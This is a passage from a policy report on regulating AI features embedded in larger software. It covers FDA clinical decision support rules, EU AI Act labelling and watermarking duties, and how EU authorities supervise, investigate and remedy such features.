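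### The American approach: one function at a time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general AI law to apply, but it regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress narrowed this definition in 2016 by excluding certain software functions, including hospital administration, some electronic patient records and some clinical decision support (software that helps professionals make decisions about a patient).

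The FDA regulates software by function, so a single program can contain regulated and unregulated parts. By statute, the agency may not regulate a non-device function merely because it shares a product with a device function. When it reviews the device function, however, it may examine how the rest of the product affects that function's safety and effectiveness. US law therefore specifies how much of a product comes under the rules when one feature does, which the EU AI Act leaves to draft guidance.

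For decision support, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out four criteria in the statute. Software is outside the definition of a device only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
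3. It supports a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

The exclusion covers only tools for professionals. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the guidance FDA revised in January 2026, confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device functions for patients and caregivers. Software also remains a device if it needs an immediate response, for example within 24 hours, or if it predicts how a patient will respond to treatment.

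The revision also relaxed the FDA's 2022 position that software should offer several options to escape regulation. The agency now accepts that a tool giving only one recommendation can escape it too. It also will not enforce device rules against some risk scores, such as one that estimates the chance of a heart attack or stroke from test results, lifestyle and demographic information.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment. The agency's commissioner presented it as promoting AI innovation, although the text does not specifically mention AI. That omission is an advantage for regulating embedded AI, because regulators don't have to decide whether logistic regression counts as AI. The same four criteria apply to a risk score however its developer calculated it.

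*Clinical decision support* (2026), from the blog DocNotes, welcomes the principle that clinicians should understand a recommendation, but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over one's own judgement, is real. A language model can produce a fluent list of reasons that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Cooley, however, finds the FDA's concern about automation bias poorly supported, since the agency cites only one article from 2004.

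### Changes the FDA approves in advance

An AI device that improves with new data normally needs another FDA review whenever a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since the law changed at the end of 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

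A hypothetical manufacturer of software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, plans to retrain it every three months and test each version on 2,000 past admissions, 100 of which involved sepsis. A new version must catch at least 85 of those cases and raise false alarms for no more than 190 of the other 1,900 patients.

| Version | Sepsis cases caught | False alarms | Result |
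|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 88 | 170 | Release under the plan |
| Summer | 93 | 260 | Outside the plan |

The summer version catches more sepsis, but staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them. The manufacturer would have to improve that version or submit it to the FDA. The EU has a similar rule on planned changes, but the American procedure is more concrete in one respect, because a public agency agrees to the plan before anyone relies on it.

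### One records program, three functions

A hospital records program might have three AI functions. A scheduling tool predicts which patients will miss appointments, a note summariser condenses long files before consultations, and a sepsis alert monitors heart rate, temperature and blood pressure on the wards.

| Function | In the US | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling tool | Not a device | Not high-risk, unless it triages emergency patients |
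| Note summariser | Not a device if it only restates the record | Not high-risk if it has no medical purpose |
| Sepsis alert | Device | High-risk, with duties from August 2028 |

US device law doesn't cover the scheduler because Congress excluded administrative software. EU device law doesn't cover it either, because filling clinic slots isn't a medical purpose. But if the company adds a mode that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, that mode performs emergency triage, which is a listed use under Annex III of the AI Act. Such a system may also be a medical device, according to the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

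The summariser is harder to classify. A list of past operations and current medicines only presents the record. If the summary adds that the symptoms suggest early heart failure, it gives a diagnostic suggestion, and in the US the company would have to meet all four criteria to stay outside device regulation. Linking each statement to the original note would help a doctor check it. In the EU, a diagnostic purpose would make the summariser a medical device, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs assessment by a notified body. An update meant to make the summaries more helpful could bring the same feature under device regulation.

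The sepsis alert is easy to classify. It analyses signals from monitors and calls for an urgent response, so it does not qualify as excluded software under the American test. In the EU it is a medical device in its own right and needs third-party assessment, so it meets both conditions of Article 6(1). The records company is its provider and the hospital is its deployer.

None of this makes the scheduler a medical device. But if the alert also uses the summaries, it may miss an infection when the summariser omits that a patient takes steroids, which can suppress a fever. The FDA could examine the summariser's effect when it reviews the alert. In the EU, the summariser would contribute to the high-risk purpose, so the company could hardly treat it as a separable function. It would be better for the company to have the alert use the original notes instead, which would also keep the regulated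 part of its program small.

### Assistants that never reach the gate

Scoping works better here than in hiring because the records company must describe the alert's purpose before selling it. An assessor can compare that description with the design, and the company and the hospital both understand how the product will be used. There are boundary cases, such as the thermostat and the heart-attack score, but they concern identifiable functions of identifiable products. The EU's version of this approach is also still untested.

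Most of these advantages disappear when the AI is a general assistant. For example, a doctor on a night shift might copy a patient's notes and blood pressure readings into the assistant in the hospital's office suite and ask whether the patient could have sepsis. The answer may influence treatment as much as the alert would. But under both American and EU law, whether a product is a medical device depends first on the purpose its maker intends. The software company sells the assistant for office work, so it is not a medical device and gets no premarket review.

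Article 3(14) also covers components whose failure endangers health or safety, but the office assistant doesn't qualify this way either, because it is not a component of a regulated product. Its wrong answer about sepsis could kill a patient, yet a boiler's combustion software would face a stricter test.

A company cannot avoid device regulation with a disclaimer alone. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from how the company sells it, so a company that advertised its assistant to emergency departments would have trouble calling it an office tool. The company would face much less regulatory risk if it stayed out of the medical market and doctors used the assistant anyway, because device law regulates what manufacturers sell and mostly leaves doctors free to decide which tools to consult.

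A hospital can narrow the gap by blocking general assistants on clinical computers or by buying one that its maker has put through device review. Blocking will be difficult if the assistant is part of the office suite that staff need for email. The doctor could then check for sepsis with either the assistant or the sepsis alert on the same screen, and only the alert would have passed a review for that purpose.

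## Labelling AI content when every editor contains AI

The high-risk rules can miss a general assistant because nobody sold it for hiring or medicine. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, doesn't depend on a listed use. It covers any AI system that converses with people or produces text, images, audio or video, including the retailer's assistant, whether the HR officer uses it to rank applicants or write to a supplier.

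### Duties on the software company and its customers

Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50(1)) and mark generated or altered content so that software can recognise it (Article 50(2)). They must also provide a way to detect the mark.

Article 50(4) sets out the deployer's main duties, which concern labels that people can see or hear. A deployer must label deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It must also label AI text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. A separate duty in Article 50(3) covers emotion recognition and the sorting of people by their biometric data. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

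Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are final but not binding. Under them, a vague notice doesn't meet the first duty, whether it is a line in the terms and conditions or a banner announcing that "services on this website use AI". But no notice is necessary where the AI is obvious, and one of the examples is an internal assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI. The retailer's HR officer may therefore see no notice.

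The European Commission expects AI agents that manage correspondence to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If an agent in the shop manager's mailbox rejects applicants without being asked, its provider should have designed it to identify itself in those emails, even if no high-risk duty applies. If the HR officer asks the assistant for the ten best CVs, reads its draft rejections and sends them personally, the applicants are dealing with a human, so they get no notice under Article 50(1) that the assistant drafted the emails or chose the shortlist.

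### Where editing ends

Article 50(2) does not require providers to mark content if the AI performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Without these exceptions the rule would be absurd, because a great many documents now pass through some AI function before anyone reads them.

The European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating anything new. This includes small corrections to grammar, readability, quality and format, but not changes that affect the content's meaning, style or intent. The test for a substantial alteration uses the same three words, so in practice the exception for standard editing overlaps with the one for alterations that are not substantial.

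The Act's marking duties apply to each output rather than to the whole product. If an assistant both corrects spelling and writes articles, the provider has to mark the articles but not the corrected spelling. This largely avoids the question of whether "the system" is a feature, an application or a whole suite, which causes much trouble elsewhere in the Act.

The amount of text or number of pixels changed doesn't determine whether content needs a mark. A translation needs none, although it replaces every word, while a summary needs one even if every fact in it comes from the original. Software that extracts data from documents for internal analysis, without summarising it, also needs no mark. The retailer's assistant would therefore have to mark a plain summary of a CV, although that summary is probably not high-risk. The mark would be of little use to the applicant, who never sees the summary.

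The May 2026 draft guidelines required a mark for translating text, removing objects and colourising black-and-white pictures, according to the law firm Covington. The retail association EuroCommerce (2026) then asked the Commission to distinguish misleading content from ordinary commercial content that a shop edits for presentation or accessibility. The final guidelines exempt translation and colourising, and require a mark for object removal only if it changes the meaning.

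### Five everyday cases

| Case | Must the provider mark it? | Must the deployer label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | No | No |
| Rewritten paragraph | Yes, if the change goes beyond minor polishing | Only if it is public-interest text without proper review |
| Phone camera's automatic enhancement | Not for ordinary corrections | Only if the result is a deepfake |
| Object removed from a photo | Yes, if this changes the picture's meaning | Only if the result is a deepfake |
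| Drafted press release | Yes | Only if it is public-interest text without proper review |

Spelling correction is the easy case because the European Commission counts it as standard editing. Someone who writes a letter and uses AI to correct four words has still written the letter.

**A rewritten paragraph** is harder. Suppose the HR officer writes a stiff reply to a complaint and clicks "make this friendlier", which changes the tone but not the facts. The guidelines require marking when rewriting changes "style, structure and meaning", which could suggest that all three have to change. But the general test is whether a change affects meaning, style *or* intent, and the exemption for polishing covers only minor changes of style. The better reading is that a thorough change of tone needs a mark.

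Whether AI-edited text must be marked may depend more on its length than its tone. Slaughter and May reports an exception for text of 200 tokens or fewer, roughly 150 English words, and doubts that it has an obvious basis in the Act. Many paragraphs are shorter than that, so if each request counts separately, someone could have the assistant rewrite a long report one paragraph at a time and end up with no marks in it.

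A phone camera may reduce noise, sharpen edges and adjust colours before its owner sees the picture. The European Commission exempts these edits and red-eye removal from marking. It requires a mark if software alters someone's body shape or skin colour, or lightens a scene so much that its message changes. A beauty filter that noticeably reshapes faces would also need a mark, even if the phone applies it by default.

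It is less clear that sharpening should be exempt when it adds detail the camera did not capture. For example, a phone might turn a distant, blurred shop sign into crisp letters by guessing what they are. The guidelines exempt sharpening and filling in pixels "for enhanced clarity", but they also state that standard editing does not generate new content. If the letters could be wrong, the phone has added something the camera did not record, so a mark seems right.

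A tourist can remove a litter bin from a beach photo with the same tool that an estate agent uses to remove a pylon from behind a house. Only the estate agent's edit is likely to mislead anyone about something that matters. The estate agent is a deployer and would probably have to label the picture as a deepfake, because the Commission treats advertising images that mislead people about a product's actual appearance as deepfakes. The tourist has no labelling duty because the Act exempts purely personal use.

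The software company has to decide whether to mark an edit without knowing any of this. Its program can recognise a pylon but can't determine that the picture is for a house sale. The company could mark every removal, including that of the litter bin, or try to guess which ones matter. Marking everything is simpler and legally safer.

A press release that the assistant drafts from three bullet points is generated text, so the software company must mark it. The retailer may also have to label it, depending on the subject and on what its staff do next. A recall of a dangerous heater concerns consumer safety, which the European Commission lists as a matter of public interest. A release about a sale on garden furniture is closer to advertising, and the guidelines exclude ordinary advertising text unless it makes claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability.

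The retailer can publish the recall notice without a label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, so correcting punctuation isn't enough. The retailer must also make it easy to find out who is responsible. The exemption ends if AI makes a substantive change after approval. If the manager approves the notice and a colleague then asks the assistant to shorten it, someone has to review it again. Staff could easily skip that second review when every document has an AI button above it.

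### How the marks work

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes one section for providers, on marking and detection, and one for deployers, on visible labels, with an optional EU icon. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the code has passed its official adequacy assessment, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance another way and can expect more questions.

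For most kinds of content, the code calls for two marks: metadata, which is information stored in the file beside the content, with a digital signature that reveals tampering; and a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the content itself. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, believes that the code's description of signed metadata currently fits only C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from.

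If the retailer's press officer copies the draft into an email, the metadata stays in the original file. A screenshot of a picture also leaves out its metadata. A watermark can stay with the copied content, but editing weakens it, and text has much less room to hide one than an image does.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model company secretly divides all tokens into two halves and nudges its model towards one half, so that 65% of the tokens the model produces come from that half. In ordinary human writing, about 50% would.

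- In 400 unedited tokens, a detector finds about 260 from the favoured half, where chance would give 200. Luck almost never produces such a gap.
- If an editor rewrites half of the text by hand, the count falls to about 230. Roughly one human text in 600 would reach that figure by accident.
- In an unedited passage of 100 tokens, the detector finds about 65 where chance would give 50, which is about as doubtful as the half-rewritten text.

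A detector that accepted a one-in-600 chance of a false positive would wrongly flag more than 1,600 of every million human texts it checked. A stricter detector would miss more AI text. Slaughter and May names the same weaknesses in real text watermarks, which can be unreliable in short passages, get lost in heavy editing and produce false positives. Stronger nudging would make the mark easier to find but interfere more with the model's choice of words. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a watermark for text, many users were angry that it could affect the output at all, although the company described the effect as imperceptible.

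Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the marks survive in practice. The guidelines define robustness as correct detection after common alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as technically feasible. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single technique meets all the Act's requirements and that no common benchmarks exist yet, so providers start by testing their marks with their own methods. One company might test its watermark on text with a few words changed, while another might use text that a second AI has paraphrased. A 95% detection rate would mean much less from the first company than from the second.

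Labelling is probably weakest when content moves from one program to another. IPTC explains that signatories promise not to strip recognisable metadata from material that enters their own AI systems, as far as feasible, and to forbid their users from deliberately removing it. But a photo may also pass through a messaging app, a website builder and a social network. The European Commission encourages companies that only pass content on to preserve the marks, but does not require it, because they are neither providers nor deployers.

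Signatories to the code must offer free detection, but for now someone who wants to check a picture may have to try one company's detector after another. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a readable marker in the content that points to the right one.

### The short transition for older systems

The extension to 2 December 2026 for older generative systems covered only marking, according to the Italian legal publication Diritto Bancario (2026). From August, providers of these systems had to tell people that they were dealing with an AI.

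The transition had a fixed end, so nobody has to decide how many updates turn an old system into a new one, as they must for high-risk systems. The provider of an office assistant from 2024 now has the same marking duty as the provider of one that went on sale last week. The European Commission confirms that the exemption for older high-risk systems has no effect on Article 50, so it doesn't remove this duty.

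Nobody has to go back and mark pictures that an AI made before August 2026. But the duty to label text depends on the date of publication, so it can cover a press release that the retailer drafted in July and published in September.

### Labels on everything

If nearly every photo and document has had some help from AI, a label on all of them gives people no information, and they will learn to ignore it, as they ignore cookie notices. The European Commission warns providers against this "banner blindness". Slaughter and May reports complaints about AI tags on lightly edited photographs and fears that proofread text will look like the work of a machine. The firm suggests that if companies mark too much content to be safe, the Act could defeat its own purpose of separating AI content from human work.

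The exemptions should limit how often people see visible labels. Corrected spelling, ordinary phone pictures and properly reviewed press releases don't need them, so labels should appear mostly on deepfakes and on public-interest text that nobody has checked. Machine-readable marks don't clutter the page, because people see the result only when they or a platform run a check.

The exemptions work less well for those hidden marks. A provider risks a large fine if it omits a required mark, but risks little if it marks a photo just because AI removed a litter bin from it. Excessive marking could arguably breach the requirement that marks reliably distinguish AI content from other content. To enforce that, however, an authority would need a clear boundary, and in photo editing the boundary depends on how an edit affects the photo's meaning. Garina also expects the line between deepfakes and ordinary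 editing to remain uncertain until authorities have decided some cases.

People who get used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled article is human work, but the review exemption lets a company publish text written entirely by AI without a label. The exemption is defensible if the rules are meant to make somebody answer for the facts, but less so if they are meant to tell readers where the words came from. The Commission gives both as reasons for the rules.

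More specific marks would help with some of these problems. "AI removed one object" is more useful to a house buyer than "AI was used", and specific marks are fairer to a photographer who only corrected the colours. The code encourages but does not require providers to record such details in the metadata, and the guidelines do not require a history of what the software changed.

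## How EU authorities find and supervise AI inside larger software

An authority that suspects a published photo lacks its AI mark can download and test it. It can't do this with an office assistant that ranks job applicants, because only the employer sees the ranking. To enforce the EU AI Act in such a case, the authority has to learn that the feature exists, obtain documents or access, decide which company is responsible, and order a remedy.

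National market surveillance authorities and the AI Office share the work of finding and supervising AI inside larger software. The national authorities check products on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office a much larger part of the work.

### Which authority is in charge

The new Article 75 in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) makes the AI Office the only supervisor for two groups of AI systems. In the first group, the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The second group consists of systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms or search engines, which the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. National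 authorities supervise almost all other AI systems.

National authorities still supervise some AI systems even if one company made both the system and its model. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems that banks or police forces provide. Office software used in hiring is not among these exceptions.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers providers. It covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. The retailer therefore remains under its national authority no matter which assistant it uses.

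Suppose a company puts the same assistant into its search engine and its messaging app. The Commission has designated the search engine as very large, but not the app.

| Situation | Who supervises? |
|---|---|
| Assistant in the search engine, on a rented model | AI Office |
| Assistant in the messaging app, on a rented model | National authority |
| Assistant in the messaging app, on the company's own model | AI Office |
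| A bakery uses the app's assistant to answer customers | National authority, for the bakery's own duties |
| The bakery builds a hiring tool on the assistant | National authority, with the bakery as provider |

If the company replaces the rented model with its own, the EU's AI Office takes over supervision of the messaging app's assistant, although users may notice no difference. Article 75(1) of the AI Act doesn't specify what happens to an investigation a national authority already opened.

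Once the company uses its own model, two complaints about the bakery can go to different authorities. If the assistant never tells customers that it is an AI, the AI Office deals with the company that designed it. If the bakery uses the assistant to make a deepfake advertisement and publishes it without a label, the national authority deals with the bakery.

The DSA also applies to the search engine. A recital of the Omnibus makes the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits required by the DSA the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI. That should save work, but the same recital lets authorities use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a DSA audit revealed an undisclosed AI feature in a search engine, for example, the AI Office would need the company's consent to use that information in a case.

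Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and summarises a paper on it by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface. Böswald regards the DSA as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, but considers the AI Act still necessary for duties concerning the model. Böswald sees the main remaining gap as institutional and thinks the Commission's two teams should connect their risk assessments.

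### How an authority learns of a feature

The European Commission expects complaints from individuals to be "an essential contribution" to enforcement, according to its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority. The AI Office has also opened three channels, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026): a form for complaints about providers it supervises, a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model.

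These channels suit a software company that can't get documentation from its model supplier. They are much less useful to a rejected applicant, who probably doesn't know that the retailer's HR officer asked an assistant for the ten best CVs. An applicant who suspects it would still need to know whether the software company made its own model, because that determines which authority handles a complaint about the assistant. The HR officer knows what happened but works for a deployer, and the whistleblower tool isn't designed for deployers' staff.

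A national authority can refer a complaint to the AI Office if the Office is responsible for the case. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. The AI Office then has up to four months to say that it will act or explain why it won't. An AI assistant updated every week could go through 17 versions in that time, so the authority should record how the assistant behaves before sending the referral.

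Some information should reach authorities without a complaint. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, and certain deployers must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights and send the authority the results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is testing a template for these assessments, which become compulsory on 2 December 2027. The assessments could show how systems are actually used, which technical documentation seldom does. But the duty falls mainly on public bodies, private firms providing public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scores or for life and health insurance, so a shop that uses AI to rank job applicants doesn't have to submit an assessment.

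### What deployers can tell an authority

Authorities could ask organisations which AI they use, but the surveys described at the start give reason to doubt the answers. In one of them, about 10% of US firms answered "don't know". Other organisations might wrongly answer "no" because they don't know that a supplier has added an AI feature to software they bought years ago.

The research on unapproved AI at work found that an employer can also know about the product without knowing how its staff use it. All these findings come from what people told researchers, not from inspections of their software, so they don't measure how many embedded features organisations overlook. But they suggest that a questionnaire would miss a lot.

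Until this summer, the Act gave organisations a stronger reason to find out what AI their staff had. Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, which is hard to do without that knowledge. The Omnibus now requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller firms, but those firms are also less likely to have someone assigned to read the notes on each software update.

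### What is left of the public register

The EU database is meant to let outsiders see some AI systems without asking the provider. It covers high-risk systems with a listed use, such as hiring, and systems whose providers claim an exemption for minor tasks under Article 6(3). The Omnibus kept registration for the exempt systems, but their entries no longer include the short summary of the provider's reasons or the list of member states where the system is available.

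For example, a vendor might register a CV program as doing only a "preparatory task". Under the old rules, the vendor's summary might have said that the program never scores applicants, and an employer who had seen a match score in the sales demonstration would have spotted the contradiction. The new entry still gives the system's purpose and the exemption the vendor relies on, but it omits the reasoning, which an outsider could have checked. Authorities also cannot search the list for exempt systems on sale in their own country.

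National authorities can still ask the provider for its written assessment. Lawmakers defended the shorter entry as proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. That is reasonable if the provider has classified its system correctly, but the register is also meant to help authorities find providers that haven't.

The retailer's assistant might not appear in the register at all. If the software company has consistently excluded hiring, the assistant has no listed purpose, so the company needs no exemption and has nothing to register. Private employers don't register their own use either. A search of the register for embedded AI will miss most of what people use. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it, though that estimate predates the spread of general-purpose assistants.

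### Documents, inspections and the responsible company

Once an authority has a suspect, its powers are considerable. According to the European Commission, national authorities can monitor systems remotely and have access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. The Omnibus gives the AI Office the same powers as national authorities for the systems it supervises, and sets out how it must use some of them:

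- It can ask for information by "simple request", which a company may decline to answer, or by a decision, which the company must obey. A misleading answer can lead to a fine in either case.
- It can order a company to explain an AI system and give access to it, and to keep data and documents that might be evidence.
- It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a court's permission, it must apply for it.

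The order to keep evidence is particularly useful with embedded AI because a software company can change a cloud feature before inspectors arrive, and nobody may be able to reproduce the version that caused the complaint. But the AI Office can't recover requests that the company never stored, and the source code can't replace them.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also get documents by asking the market surveillance authority under the amended Article 77. The authority must request the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. But the article covers only documents that exist because of the AI Act. If the assistant was never high-risk, the Act required nobody to write a risk assessment about hiring, so an equality body would have to rely on its powers under discrimination law.

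The authority next has to decide who the provider is. For the ninety CVs, that depends on the disputed rules on intended purpose, which two authorities may have to apply to the same facts. If the software company runs its own model, the AI Office would decide whether the company excluded hiring clearly enough, while the national authority would decide whether the retailer changed the assistant's purpose. The AI Office could conclude that the retailer was responsible, while the national authority concluded that the software company was. Article 75 requires the authorities to cooperate, but a duty to cooperate doesn't settle whose reading prevails.

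The Omnibus closes one gap in responsibility by letting authorities fine companies that breach Article 25(2) or (4), which require them to cooperate with a new provider or to make a written agreement with the provider they supply. A hiring start-up whose supplier refuses to help can therefore point to a possible fine, but it still has to wait for an authority to act.

### Article 80 and systems wrongly called low-risk

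Article 80 gives authorities a way to challenge a provider that has wrongly exempted its own system. The full text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* page, describes the steps:

1. An authority that has "sufficient reason" to think an exempt system is high-risk evaluates it against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance and can set a deadline.
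3. If people use the system in other countries too, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can move on to restricting or withdrawing the system.

A provider also faces a fine if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. The authority would have to show that the provider did this on purpose. Internal emails about avoiding a conformity assessment would be good evidence. A provider that misread the guidelines in good faith could avoid the fine by correcting the system by the deadline.

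This procedure works well for the CV program whose provider claims it does only a preparatory task. The provider is named, and an authority can compare its written assessment and register entry with what the program does.

The Article 80 procedure works less well for a general assistant. The article's heading refers broadly to systems that providers classify as not high-risk when applying Annex III, but its first paragraph covers only systems classified that way "pursuant to Article 6(3)". A software company that excludes hiring in its terms is denying that hiring is a purpose of the product, rather than claiming an exemption for a minor task. On this wording, an authority would have to use its general powers to investigate a breach instead of this procedure. A company that wanted to avoid the procedure would therefore do better to disclaim the use than to claim an exemption.

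Article 80 has been in force since August 2026, but the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk start only in December 2027. Until then, authorities have no high-risk classifications to correct.

### Remedies for one feature in a large product

The usual remedy is an order to fix the system. Before the AI Office makes a finding of non-compliance, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. For instance, the maker of an office suite could promise that its assistant will not rank applicants. If the company broke that promise, the AI Office could reopen the case and impose a fine.

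The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it obeys. For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of €73 billion, or €200 million a day, the penalty could reach €10 million a day.

Withdrawal is harder to use as a remedy when AI is embedded in larger software. If the feature is a separate cloud service, its maker can switch it off for EU customers and leave the rest of the software suite running. But the same assistant may also run the suite's search, meeting notes and help pages for people with poor eyesight. An order to withdraw "the system" could remove all of these to stop a use found in only a few HR departments. If the model runs on people's phones, the maker has to get an update to every phone, and some owners won't install it.

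The lack of a clear boundary between feature, application and suite complicates the choice of remedy as well as the start of a case. A supplier can tell an authority that the features are inseparable, and the authority may need weeks with the source code to check. It may also hesitate to disrupt thousands of hospitals and schools that depend on the suite. Binding commitments look like the more realistic remedy for such products, provided somebody tests whether the supplier keeps them after each update.

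### Who is ready, and what they have done

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Euronews (2025) reported in September that Ireland had named about 15 and was among the few countries ready to enforce the rules. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, found only eight of the 27 required national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. The Commission's page marked three of those eight as awaiting a final national decision. These contact points matter for embedded AI because national authorities need them to refer cases to the AI Office.

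By September, only Bulgaria and Iceland still lacked a defined enforcement structure, according to Cabas Arráiz (2026). *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* mapped 72 bodies with duties under the Act in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. The map includes bodies named in national laws and government decisions but not yet on the Commission's lists, so it is a better guide to legal progress than to whether authorities are ready to take complaints. On 6 August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor, so Danes had nowhere to complain.

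Two-thirds of the countries on the map divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and telecoms. These regulators know their sectors, which helps with a credit-scoring program. But an office suite belongs to no sector, and its AI assistant could concern several regulators at once. Marcelin notes researchers' concern that enforcement will be uneven between countries, and it seems just as likely to be uneven within a country.

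Published staff numbers for the AI Office are small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) lists 36 people in the office's evaluation unit in late July. Uuk's October newsletter cites a *New York Times* figure of about 40 in the office's AI safety unit. Neither figure covers everyone who might work on embedded AI, but these specialists also have to examine the most powerful models. The Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" for the office but gives no number. It also lets the office hire outside experts, borrow national investigators and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. These powers may help more quickly than recruitment.

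The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models also took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that the Office can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the Commission sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

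All of this concerns models and the companies that train them. Member states compared their experience with market surveillance and the banned practices at a meeting on 18 November, but no authority seems to have announced a fine or an order over an AI feature inside a larger product. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the high-risk rules haven't started. But the bans and transparency rules already apply to embedded AI, so an authority could have started with an emotion-recognition feature in a workplace program or a chat assistant that doesn't identify itself as AI.

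### Does it help that suppliers are few?

Supervision may be easier if a handful of companies supply the models and office software that most organisations use. An authority could then inspect one supplier and correct a feature for millions of people at once, without visiting every retailer. The September letters support this view to some extent, since the Commission contacted more than 30 companies in a single round.

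The argument is convincing for duties that are the same for every customer. One order to the maker of a messaging app could ensure that its assistant identifies itself in every conversation. The same goes for marking generated images and enforcing an outright ban on a feature. The AI Office was given exclusive supervision of the largest integrated suppliers partly for this reason, and it is better placed than 27 national authorities to negotiate with them.

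The argument is weaker when many software companies build on the same developer's model. If 500 companies do so, the AI Office supervises the developer, but national authorities supervise the 500 products unless an exception applies. Each product has its own instructions, filters and sales material, so checking the model won't reveal which companies sell their products for use in hiring.

Large suppliers might be able to detect uses as well as features, because requests to a cloud assistant pass through their servers. A supplier could, for example, count how often customers upload batches of CVs and ask for a ranking, which would give authorities an estimate of a use they can now hardly observe. But the supplier would have to analyse confidential files from every customer, including those not involved in recruitment, and the count wouldn't cover models that run on the device. A count without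 names would be less intrusive, but it would only show how common the practice was, not which employers to investigate.

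## The US government's inventory of its own AI

The US government has tried to list the AI in its own offices every year. This should be easier than a regulator's usual task of finding AI in offices it doesn't run, because the government buys the software, employs the people who use it and can order them to answer questions. If it still misses the AI features in its word processors, an outside regulator is unlikely to do better with the software used by a retailer.

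An executive order introduced the inventory in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, decides what agencies must report.

### The exception for common products

The 2022 act defines an AI system broadly. The definition covers software made primarily for AI, and also AI that forms part of another system or of an agency's ordinary work. It excludes any "common commercial product" that has AI built into it, and Congress gave word processors and map navigation systems as examples.

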